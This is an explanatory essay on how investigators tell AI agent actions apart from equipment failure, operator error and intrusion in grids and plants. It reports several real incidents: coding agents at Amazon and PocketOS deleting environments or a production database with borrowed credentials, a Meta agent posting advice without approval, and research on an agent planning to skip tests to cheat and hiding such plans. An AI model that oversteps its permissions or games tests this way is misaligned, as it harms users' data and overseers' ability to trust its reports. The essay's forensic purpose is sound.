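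A successful repair does not always identify a cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. *CausalFlow* (2026) generates several alternatives for a step and holds the step responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. In the invented case, replacing 300 with 600 at the end would prevent the blackout, so that step would count as responsible even if the real mistake was to trust the reading much earlier. Shah looks for the latest step at which a new decision would still change the outcome, while Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest decisive mistake. Two tools could therefore identify different steps from the same log even if both worked correctly.

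None of these benchmarks involves a grid or a plant, so their scores are at best a rough guide to how such tools would perform in one. A narrower test might be more useful for the invented blackout. Shah's tool lets an investigator replace what an agent observed and then continue the run. If the agent proposes 600 MW once it has the true reading, the frozen reading explains the bad proposal. If it still proposes 300 MW, the investigator should look for a fault in the agent.

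## Telling an AI agent from conventional automation and equipment failure

An investigator who suspects an AI agent can usually start by testing the equipment around it. A relay or a remedial action scheme responds the same way to the same inputs, so engineers can replay the recorded currents and voltages through it and check whether it should have acted. If it should have, its written logic explains the action, although an agent may still have chosen the settings. How much the replay can show depends on the records.

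### What the recorders capture

Grids and plants keep several kinds of record. The time resolutions below are typical, and older equipment can be much coarser.

| Record | Contents | Time between readings |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-of-events log | Each change of state in a breaker, contact or alarm | 1 millisecond |
| Fault recorder | Voltage and current waveforms for a few seconds around a disturbance | 0.1 to 1 millisecond |
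| Relay event file | Waveforms as the relay measured them, its internal decisions, often its settings | 0.1 to 4 milliseconds |
| Synchronized phasor measurements | Size and angle of voltages and currents, recorded continuously | 17 to 40 milliseconds |
| Supervisory system (SCADA) log | Measurements, alarms and commands | 2 to 10 seconds |
| Plant historian | Temperatures, levels, valve positions and target values | 1 second to 1 minute |

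Phasor measurements are timestamped using satellite time, so an engineer can compare readings from two substations hundreds of kilometers apart. But each value summarizes a cycle or more of the wave, which blurs faster changes. To save space, many data historians discard a reading that hardly differs from the one before, so a small, quick valve movement may leave no trace.

The relay event file is usually the most useful record for finding a cause, because it alone shows what the relay measured and which of its internal elements triggered the trip. A separate fault recorder can show that the current was high, but not that the relay detected it.

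The speed of an action also helps identify its source. If a breaker opened 40 milliseconds after a fault began, no language model chose that action at the time, since such a model normally needs a second or more to produce an answer. If a valve moved 30 seconds after an alarm, an agent, an operator or a slow control loop could have moved it. These comparisons require accurate clocks, because even a log with millisecond resolution can put events in the wrong order if its clock is 200 milliseconds late.

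### Putting the recorded inputs back through the controller

The main test is to feed the recorded inputs and the settings on file into the conventional controller, or an exact software copy of it, and see whether it produces the recorded action. Take an overcurrent relay on the line that feeds a factory. Many such relays follow a standard curve that makes them wait longer for small overloads than for large ones:

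trip time in seconds = D × (19.61 / (M² − 1) + 0.491)

M is the current divided by the relay's threshold. D is the time dial, a setting that engineers raise to slow the relay. With a threshold of 1,000 amperes and D at 0.5, a current of 2,000 amperes trips the breaker after 3.5 seconds. The factory's largest pump draws that much for two seconds when it starts, so it should start without tripping the breaker.

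Suppose the pump starts and the breaker opens after 1.4 seconds. The settings on file would not give that delay, so something else happened. Only certain changes would give 1.4 seconds, and calculating which ones narrows the search.

| Explanation | What the replay shows | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something changed a setting | The relay trips at 1.4 seconds if D is 0.2 | Settings in the relay that differ from the approved file, and perhaps a log of the time and account |
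| The relay measured the current wrongly | It trips at 1.4 seconds if it measures about 3,080 amperes | A higher current in the relay's event file than in a separate fault recorder |
| The relay itself is faulty | A healthy relay of the same model does not trip | A self-test alarm, or another early trip on the test bench |
| The command came from elsewhere | The relay has no reason to trip | No trip decision in the relay's file, and an "open" command in the SCADA log |

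An agent could have changed a setting or sent an outside command, but the investigator needs a record linking the agent to that action. This link is hard to establish if the agent works through an operator's account. A wrong measurement or a faulty relay suggests equipment failure, unless an intruder has disguised sabotage as a breakdown. Intermittent faults are the hardest to explain because the relay may work perfectly in a bench test.

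Some equipment failures leave a visibly broken part. In July 2025 a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The wire explained the loss of the line, but the expert panel had to account separately for an unexpected drop in generation that followed in one part of the system and overloaded other lines.

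A matching replay shows that the written logic would have produced the action, but another controller might have produced the same one. For the tank described earlier, the model predictive control program and the trained controller would both open the valve by about 1% at a level of 50. An investigator therefore has to find out which of them was controlling the valve at the time, usually from the operating mode stored in the historian.

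A replay may also fail to match what the device did even though nothing went wrong. AGC and many plant controllers carry forward a sum of past errors, so the same reading can lead to different actions at different times, and a replay that starts without that sum may not match. A replay on a different firmware version may not match either. It is sensible to replay a few ordinary events first to see how closely the copy follows the real device.

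The test takes the inputs and settings as given, which is a serious limit in the invented blackout. The remedial action scheme and both relays followed their settings, so all three pass. An investigator who stopped there would report that the automation worked and miss the agent. After the test, the investigator must then find out where each setting came from.

### How often protection goes wrong by itself

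Relays act wrongly fairly often when no AI is involved. The industry calls it a misoperation when a protection system fails to operate, operates too slowly, or operates when it should not. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) counted 133 misoperations in 2024, down from 277 in 2016, in a region covering parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states.

The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection operated. For 138-kilovolt equipment, it ranged from 4.4% in 2022 to 9.7% in 2020. At 500 and 765 kilovolts, it ranged from about 12% to around 30% or more. Those high rates are based on few operations, and ReliabilityFirst does not consider them a large concern.

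Between 2020 and 2024, 44% of misoperations came from failed components, including relays, the circuits that supply them with measurements and power, and communication links. Another 39% came from human error, such as wrong settings, faulty logic or design, and mistakes left uncorrected after maintenance. In some cases, technicians had left test switches open or loaded settings into the wrong relay. The remaining 17% had unknown causes or did not fit the other categories.

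These figures give investigators good reason to suspect conventional automation and its maintenance first after a wrong trip. Few utilities are known to let an agent change protection settings, while broken parts and bad settings cause misoperations every year. Reading a relay's settings also takes much less work than reconstructing what an agent did.

If an agent rarely causes misoperations, it takes strong evidence to show that it caused a particular one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one misoperation in 50 at some utility starts with its agent, which makes the odds 1 to 49. An investigator learns that the agent was reviewing relay settings that week, and judges this ten times as likely if the agent was responsible as if it was not. The odds rise to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. If a log instead shows that the agent's account changed this particular relay shortly before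 the trip, the investigator might judge that 1,000 times as likely if the agent was responsible. The odds would then be 1,000 to 49, a probability of about 95%.

The base rate describes thousands of relays across a region, so it is a limited guide to one substation where a utility gave an agent access last month. It could also hide agents' mistakes in future, because the natural label for a bad threshold entered by an agent would be "Incorrect Settings", which ReliabilityFirst counts as human performance. The cases with unknown causes are not evidence of AI, since some misoperations went unexplained long before utilities had agents.

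Some causes may be listed as unknown only because companies haven't finished investigating or recording them. ReliabilityFirst says companies often don't correct an entry after reviewers comment on it, or forget to update it when they find the cause. It says they also tend to put equipment back into service quickly, without a thorough diagnosis. This is understandable when customers have no power, but it makes a faulty relay harder to tell from a bad command later.

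### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how investigators separate causes when thousands of devices act within a minute and a half. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's presentation of its findings, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by overvoltage and gives no single root cause.

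Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power flow that maintains electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. If a generator absorbing it disconnects, the voltage rises and can push the next generator past its own limit, as happened in Spain. The panel's findings cover automatic disconnections, weak voltage control and operators' actions, and each left different evidence.

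The automatic disconnections came last and happened fastest. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW near Badajoz followed 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces immediately after that. The panel found that many protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some plants had thresholds below the required limits, and some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. A relay set this way would pass the reproduction test because it operated according to its settings.

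The Granada trip also shows how easily the test can go wrong. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was 417.9 kilovolts at the time, as Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, report from the panel's findings. Spanish rules allowed up to 435, so someone who replayed only the grid voltage would conclude that an overvoltage relay had no reason to act. But the relevant voltage is the one at the relay, which may be on the other side of a transformer. At the standard ratio of 400 to 220, 417.9 kilovolts becomes about 230. If the transformer's adjustable ratio happened to raise the lower side by 6%, a relay there would measure about 244 and might trip quite properly. (The 6% is an illustration, not a finding about Granada.)

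Voltage control was already weak before generators disconnected. Renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output and did not respond to voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large plants of this kind cut their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha calculate that this would change reactive power by about 100 megavars at a power factor of 0.98. The plants were following the rules for renewable generators, and doing so made the voltage rise. By contrast, some conventional generators did not meet the requirement to match their reactive power target at least 75% of the time.

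Operators began intervening half an hour before the collapse. In response to two episodes of oscillation, at 12:03 and 12:19, the Spanish and French control rooms reduced exports and reconnected lines. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the operating range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage was low during the oscillations. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. The rest had to be switched on manually, which was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

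The panel also used simulations to test which conditions mattered. Larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine. More inertia, the resistance to frequency change that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Replaying an event across a whole grid this way requires a good model of the grid. The panel recommended that operators save a shared snapshot of their grid models immediately after any major event.

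Interested parties drew different conclusions about the causes. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, announced that it had not failed, and listed the root causes as two oscillations, incorrect generator disconnections and generators' inadequate voltage control. The panel's own summary also lists the manually operated reactors, and states that the report does not assign liability. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts more weight on the control room, and counts over 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage control. Two large Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, which relied on the panel's earlier factual report.

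The panel could not determine why some generating units had tripped before the blackout because fault recordings were missing, according to its statement quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). The owners all said they did not have the recordings. Many clocks were also too inaccurate to establish the exact order of events, and some disconnections happened in parts of the grid that the operators could not fully observe. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output quickly or disconnected for unknown reasons.

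Much of the difficulty was getting data from other companies. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but several Spanish distributors and generating companies did not provide data of sufficient quality. The panel has called for a permanent data-sharing system so that the next investigation does not have to wait for lawyers to negotiate access.

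Nobody can run the reproduction test on the trips without recordings, so a low threshold, a faulty relay and a remote command would all look the same. There is no sign that an AI agent was involved, and the cascade can be explained without one. Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism on a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes using ordinary controls and relays. Their simulation supports the general explanation, but it does not model Spain's grid and cannot show why any particular plant disconnected.

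EPRI also noted that the reports published by then did not document which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. This gap would matter a great deal if control rooms adopted agents, because investigators who do not list the software in use cannot rule out that some of it gave bad advice.

### When an agent wrote the settings or the code

The hardest case is one in which an agent changes something and a conventional device acts on it weeks later. Suppose an agent lowered the factory relay's time dial (D) from 0.5 to 0.2 three weeks before the pump started, so that the relay would clear faults faster. Replaying the pump start at both settings shows whether the relay malfunctioned and whether the change caused the trip. With D at 0.2, the relay trips after 1.4 seconds, so it worked as set. With D at 0.5, it would have waited 3.5 seconds, and the pump's current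 would have fallen before then. The relay therefore tripped because of the agent's change, and the formal effect measures apply to that change just as they would to something the agent did on the morning of the trip.

An agent's part in an incident is harder to identify when it wrote control code than when it supplied a single number. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had agents build the control software for a small sorting workstation in a Shenzhen laboratory, with a conveyor, a robot arm, a camera and two sensors. One agent coordinated the work, and two others handled the robot and the camera. All three used a language model to write, test and install the code, which then ran on a small separate computer. The sorting program followed fixed logic, and no language model chose the robot's moves while the program ran.

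The agents built a working sorter and revised it when the task changed, but they made design choices that nobody could later explain. One version of the program kept checking its sensors while the robot moved, but the next waited for the robot to finish before checking again. The records do not show what requirement or constraint led to the change.

That choice could cause an accident long after installation. The program matches each item that reaches the robot to the oldest entry in a queue of camera results. If an item passed the sensor while the program was waiting for the robot, that item's entry could stay in the queue, and the program would sort the next item by the wrong result. Liu and colleagues do not report that this happened, but they describe a related error in a deployment report. The report stated that the program would not miss sensor signals during image recognition because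 the program had sent the conveyor a stop command, but nobody had checked how long the conveyor took to stop.

If such a fault occurred in a plant, an investigator could reproduce it by replaying the sensor signals through the installed code, provided the signals were recorded finely enough. The investigator would correctly conclude that fixed logic had selected the wrong bin. That conclusion would not settle whether to call the fault a design error, an action by the agent, or both.

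There are good reasons for the label "design error." The mistake was in the program before it ran, and it would be just as harmful if a person had written it. A company that installs code without adequate tests also has a problem that better agents will not entirely fix. Engineers do not blame a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, for every mistake in the code.

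The comparison with a compiler is weak, though, because a compiler translates decisions that someone has already made. The agents in Shenzhen received a sorting rule that did not specify whether the program should monitor its sensors while the robot moved, so they decided this themselves. Liu and colleagues usefully distinguish behavior that the task requires from choices that it leaves open. If an agent followed wrong instructions, the design error belongs to the people who wrote them, but if it filled a gap in the instructions badly, the result is both a design error and something the agent did.

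Most cases of this kind therefore seem to be both design errors and agent actions, since the first label describes what was wrong and the second describes what produced it. The trip itself still counts as conventional automation because no learned model selected it, but the setting or line of code that led to the trip does not.

If any trace of an agent's work were enough to make AI part of an incident, nearly every incident would qualify once agents write most industrial software. This is much less of a problem if the investigator has to identify a particular value or piece of logic that the agent chose, and show that the incident would have been less likely with the earlier version or a reasonable alternative. Changes after the agent's choice also matter. If an agent chose a suitable threshold in May and the utility rerouted power over the line in July without reviewing the threshold, the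 main failure was the missing review.

Five kinds of change record would decide most of these cases:

1. **The installed version.** Investigators need the settings or code from the device itself, copied before anyone repairs it, because the approved file may differ from what was running.
2. **The change history.** It should show the previous value, the time of the change and the account that made it. An agent needs its own account, or its changes will look like an engineer's.
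3. **The instructions.** The request and specification given to the agent show whether it followed a bad requirement or filled a gap.
4. **The agent's working record.** This includes the model version, the data it read, the tests it ran and the reasons it gave, though a stated reason is not proof of the real one.
5. **Review and later edits.** These show who approved the change, what they tested, and whether a person altered the agent's work afterwards.

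The change history matters most, followed by the instructions, because without the history the investigator can usually establish only that a setting was bad. With both records, the investigator can often tell whether the agent introduced the error, even if nobody can say why.

Investigators need these records because an agent may not keep to its assigned role. In the Shenzhen trials, the coordinating agent wrote robot motion code that its instructions had assigned to the robot agent, and handed over the task only after a reminder. Someone who relied on the assigned roles would have examined the wrong agent. Liu and colleagues also point out that investigators in industry would have to establish which revision ran and what the equipment did. For example, a robot arm may have moved even if the acknowledgement of the command was lost.

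A utility that deletes its agents' working records after 30 days would lose the explanation for a relay setting that first mattered in a storm six weeks later. It would be better to keep each record for as long as the setting or code stays in service, plus the time needed to investigate an incident on its last day of use.

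## Telling an AI agent from operator error

In December 2025, an Amazon service that helps cloud customers track their spending failed in one region. The Financial Times reported two months later that the disruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to The Standard's summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing setup it was working on. Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

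Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" in its statement. An engineer had used a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected, according to a company comment quoted in Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*. That explains why the deletion was possible, while the Financial Times described Kiro choosing it. Both accounts can be true. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a less drastic choice by Kiro would have avoided it, so both the broad role and Kiro's choice pass the but-for test.

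Amazon went further and called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, because the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. An engineer with that role could certainly have deleted the environment, but the agent's contribution depends on how much more often it would do so than an engineer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers facing the same repair would delete a live environment once in 200 attempts and the agent once in 10. The permissions would be equally wrong in both cases, but the agent would make an outage 20 times as likely. "Coincidence" would be a fair description if the two rates were equal.

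Nobody outside Amazon can tell which account is closer to the truth. Amazon never released its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This suggests that a missing check mattered as well as a badly configured role, whether a person or an AI agent was using that role.

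### Who proposed, who approved, who executed

At Meta in March 2026, a person made the harmful change on an agent's advice. An engineer had used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question from an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. Landymore recounts in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* that another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data.

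Meta stressed that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have checked it. Information Age groups this reply with Amazon's as a case of blaming human error. Meta's argument is stronger than Amazon's because the agent did not change the data permissions. But posting the answer was also an action, and the engineer who had asked for the analysis never approved the post.

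In March, Amazon described a similar incident in its retail business. It said that one of several recent outages involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This is the closest real parallel to the stale reading in the invented blackout. Amazon nevertheless said that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread too widely. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC found that the reference had been removed before the meeting for which Amazon prepared the document. The removal may have been meant to correct a mistake or to protect the company's image, and an investigator would want the earlier draft in either case.

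No human approved the agent's action in the PocketOS incident of 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses, and its founder was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential problem, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to the hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live database, and the command deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

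Railway agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains and says nothing warned him that it could do more. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the route the agent used had no delay. Railway later recovered all the data. The machine-written entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still reports significant data loss, so an investigator should not rely on such summaries for the outcome.

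"Operator error" could refer to a different step in each of these incidents.

| Incident | Who or what proposed the harmful step | Who approved it | Who or what executed it | Was approval a real check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud, December 2025 | Kiro, according to the Financial Times | Engineers let Kiro make changes, but it is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion | Kiro | Probably not |
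| Amazon retail, early 2026 | An AI tool, from an outdated wiki | The engineer who followed the advice | The same engineer | Unknown |
| Meta, March 2026 | An in-house agent | Nobody approved the post, and a second employee accepted the advice | The second employee | Not before posting, and too weak afterwards |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A coding agent | Nobody | The agent, through Railway's servers | There was no approval |
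| Invented blackout | An AI agent | The operator | The remedial action scheme, as armed | Doubtful, with 40 suggestions to review |

A person can make a mistake in the instructions, the permissions, the approval or the execution. At PocketOS, leaving a powerful token in a file was arguably a human error, but deleting the database was a separate error. An incident report is much more useful if it identifies the step where each error occurred, not just the person involved.

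Small changes to the invented case would change the finding:

| What the records show | Reasonable finding |
|---|---|
| The agent proposed 600 MW, and the operator typed 300 | Operator error. The agent was involved but did not contribute. |
| The operator told the agent to enter 300 MW, and it did | The operator's decision, which the agent carried out |
| The agent proposed 300 MW and warned that the reading had not changed for an hour, and the operator accepted | A bad proposal and an operator error, because the operator had the information needed to refuse |
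| The agent proposed 300 MW without a warning, and the operator accepted | A bad proposal and a failed check. Whether the operator made an error depends on what they could have known. |

### Whether approval was a real check

Approval works as a check only if the person has enough information to spot a bad proposal, enough time to review it, and the authority to refuse it. Suppose the operator in the invented case had 20 minutes to review the 40 suggestions. If comparing an armed amount with the live flow means opening another display and takes two minutes, checking every suggestion would take 80 minutes. The operator could properly check at most ten, and would have to guess which ones to check.

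People also check automated advice less than they should, even when they have time, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and monitored worse than participants without one. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and the fully reliable instruments in front of them. An operator who accepts 300 MW while another display shows the true flow would be making the second kind of mistake.

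Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. CISA and its partners warn in their guidance that reliance on AI can reduce oversight and awareness in plants, and they recommend teaching staff to compare AI output with other sources, such as a second sensor. Given the earlier research, making this comparison a required step in the approval screen would probably be safer than relying on staff to remember their training.

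Users may also stop approving individual actions. Information Age cites an Anthropic study in which about 20% of new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, auto-approved all its actions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience. They may have had good reason to trust the agent with their work, and a programmer can often undo a bad edit. The same habit would be harder to defend in a control room, where a mistake could cause a blackout that can't be undone. An investigator needs to know which approval setting was active during the incident, since the official procedure may describe a different one.

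The share of bad suggestions an operator caught is better evidence of rubber-stamping than the overall approval rate. An operator who accepted 1,176 of 1,200 suggestions (98%) checked them perfectly if the other 24 were the only bad ones. A utility could measure the catch rate by mixing known errors into a training simulator. If an operator rejected 2 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 10%, although with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

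This changes how to read the earlier replays of the blackout, in which suppressing the operator's acceptance cut blackouts from 97 to 5 in 100, an effect of 0.92. Suppose approval normally catches one bad proposal in ten. Faced with this proposal, a utility that approved everything automatically would have 97 blackouts in 100, and one with this operator would have:

0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 88

The approval step therefore prevents about 9 blackouts in 100, while a perfect check would prevent 92. The 0.92 figure shows that a refusal would have prevented the blackout that evening, but it doesn't measure how likely a refusal was.

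Attributing an incident has a different purpose from holding operators accountable. If investigators record only "operator error", the utility will probably retrain or replace the operator and leave the next one with 40 suggestions to check in 20 minutes. Accountability is still a reasonable concern, because a person who accepts a setting is supposed to stand behind it, and operators who expect investigators to excuse a weak check may check even less. Some cases are also clearly operator error, such as accepting a proposal without opening it when there was plenty of time.

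### Where the agent's action came from

An agent's own records can help show whether a person asked for an action. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands, send messages and schedule its own tasks. They installed it on a virtual computer, gave it a series of tasks, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. The most detailed record was the session transcript, which holds the user's messages, any reasoning the model's provider released, and every tool call with its result.

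They propose classifying each action in one of four ways:

- **Instructed:** the user directly asked for it.
- **Interpreted:** the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction.
- **Self-initiated:** the agent started it without being asked.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence does not settle the matter.

Both published accounts of PocketOS suggest that the deletion was self-initiated. At Meta, the engineer asked for the analysis, but whether the posting was self-initiated or an interpretation of the request depends on the request's exact wording. Kiro's deletion can't be classified from the public evidence, because nobody outside Amazon has seen what the engineers asked for.

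It can be hard to tell whether an agent was interpreting its instructions or acting on its own initiative. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS agent was working from an interpretation of its task and saw deletion as a reasonable step, so even that case is less clear. One practical test is whether a competent person with the same instructions would have considered the action part of the job. By that test, fixing a credential problem in a test system would count as part of the job, but deleting a storage volume with a token from an unrelated file would not.

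The classification does not show who made the mistake. In the invented blackout, the utility asked the agent to review settings and suggest changes, so the proposal was within its instructions, but the 300 MW figure was still wrong. An operator could also directly instruct an agent to do something dangerous. Investigators therefore also need to consider Ezell and colleagues' system, contextual and cognitive factors. A vague instruction and an overly broad permission are contextual factors, so the same analysis would cover both Amazon's "user error" and Kiro's bad choice.

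Ezell and colleagues also match these factors to the records that can test them. User prompts and outside information help with contextual factors. The standing instructions that a developer gives the model, and logs from the software around it, help with system factors. The model's reasoning, responses and actions bear on all three kinds. At PocketOS, for example, the token's broad access was a contextual factor. Crane says the agent had rules against destructive commands, so the fact that nothing enforced them was a system factor. The agent's apparent assumption that the volume belonged only to the test system was a cognitive error. (By "cognitive" Ezell and colleagues mean a visible flaw in behavior, and they do not assume that the agent thinks like a person.)

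Some of these records disappear quickly. The version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert studied deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when its logging system starts up. Session transcripts last longer, and even a deleted session stays on the disk under a new name. But the software does not save the full context the model received at each step, and the agent's memory files may have changed before anyone examines them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. A utility with such an agreement would have to keep its own copies.

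Repeating a request to an agent may not reproduce its action. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks instead. An investigator who looked only for scheduled jobs could wrongly conclude that the agent had done nothing.

### When an agent uses an operator's login

Suppose the control system's log for the invented blackout contains one relevant line, which shows that operator 7 changed the armed amount from 600 to 300 MW at 18:42:10. The line would be the same whether the operator typed the number without help, the operator accepted the agent's suggestion, the agent entered the number under the operator's login, or an intruder entered it using a stolen password.

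Other records can help separate these possibilities. The workstation may have logged keyboard activity, and the agent's transcript may contain a matching tool call. Timing also helps, since a person can't type 12 new settings in four seconds. But this evidence is indirect, and an agent that works by controlling the operator's screen and mouse could leave traces much like a person's.

CISA and its partners advise plant owners to keep logs that let people trace AI decisions afterwards, and to give the AI an identity in those logs that is "distinct from any typical machine or user identifiers". The PocketOS deletion shows why an ordinary machine identity is not enough. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's servers accepted the agent's request as they would one from a person or an automated deployment script. The token identified the customer's account but not what was using it. Without the customer's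 own records, the deletion could easily have looked like Crane's mistake or a faulty script.

If a utility requires one person to propose a setting and another to approve it, an agent that shares both people's logins could do both. A shared login also prevents the utility from calculating the agent's error rate, because the agent's changes are mixed with the operator's. The agent gets every permission the operator has, and the utility can't disable the login without locking out the operator.

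Many organizations already have trouble explaining what their software accounts do. Information Age cites a survey of 2,000 decision makers by Delinea, a security company that sells tools for managing such accounts. In the survey, 59% of Australian respondents said they could "always or often" explain actions by non-human accounts with privileged access, compared with 68% in Britain and 69% in the United States. These are respondents' own estimates, so the true figures could well be lower.

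Giving the agent its own account would fix much of this, but it would not show who told the agent to act. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also record how an agent got access to each tool, such as through a user's credentials, a developer's credentials or an account it created itself. This mattered at PocketOS, where the agent had found the token in a file. Records of delegation need similar care. When OpenClaw's main agent starts a helper agent, its instructions appear in the helper's transcript under the label "user", so someone who read only that transcript might think a person had given the order.

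A good log for the invented case would record the proposal, the approval and the change separately:

| Time | Identity | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:41:52 | Agent 3, working for operator 7 | Proposed 300 MW, using a flow reading from 17:30 |
| 18:42:03 | Operator 7 | Opened the proposal |
| 18:42:08 | Operator 7 | Accepted the proposal |
| 18:42:10 | Settings server | Changed the armed amount from 600 to 300 MW |

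From these four lines, an investigator would know that the agent used a reading more than an hour old and that the operator looked at the proposal for five seconds. The investigator could then ask whether the screen showed the reading's age. Older control systems may support only a few shared accounts, so some utilities would have to keep this log in a separate program between the agent and the control system.

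### An agent's account of its own reasons

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession and treated it as proof that the agent knew the rules and ignored them.

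Such a reply is weak evidence of what led to the action. The model generates it from the conversation so far, which by then includes the user's anger and the discovery that the database is missing. The explanation may not match the process that produced the command. An investigator could use the transcript to check some of the reply's claims, such as whether the agent opened the documentation or whether anyone had asked it to delete something, but not to confirm that the agent "guessed".

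Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, since it can't be a reaction to the outcome, but investigators may not see all of it. Gruber and Hilgert found that for leading models such as Claude and Gemini, the provider returns a summary along with an encrypted version that outsiders can't read. They found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, insightful and comprehensive. They also cite research by model providers and others showing that models often don't mention the cues that shaped their answers.

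Training can make an agent's written reasoning a less reliable record of its behavior. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on an OpenAI agent that wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat an evaluation by skipping software tests. Baker and colleagues also found that strongly penalizing a model for writing such plans can lead it to hide the bad behavior, so the record may look cleaner even though the agent behaves no better.

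Investigators therefore cannot clear an agent just because its recorded reasoning shows no fault. In the invented case, the agent might have reused an old flow reading to avoid another database query, and its reasoning might say only that it had "reviewed current conditions". The tool log would reveal the reuse because it would contain no new query. When the reasoning and the log conflict, investigators should trust the log, provided the agent could not alter it.

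Operators and AI agents can both give unreliable explanations. An operator may sincerely remember checking a display that they never opened. Investigators still interview operators because their answers suggest what to look for, and an agent's stated reasons can be used the same way. If the agent wrote that it chose 300 MW because the flow was low, the investigator can replay the decision with a higher flow. If the proposal stays at 300 MW, the low flow was probably not the reason.

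A utility can't tell by observing a model whether training rewarded or penalized its written reasoning, so the utility would have to ask the vendor, preferably before buying the agent, and keep the answer with the other records for that model version.

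## Telling an AI agent from malware and intruders

Plant investigators confused attacks and accidents long before AI agents existed. In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, kept stopping when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the control center. The control system was new, so the faults looked at first like installation problems. In March an engineer from the installing company began recording the radio traffic between pumping stations and found messages sent under a false station number. In April police stopped the car of Vitek Boden, a former employee of that company, and found a laptop and a radio inside. In a 2008 case study, Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss report at least 46 interventions and a spill of about 800,000 liters of raw sewage.

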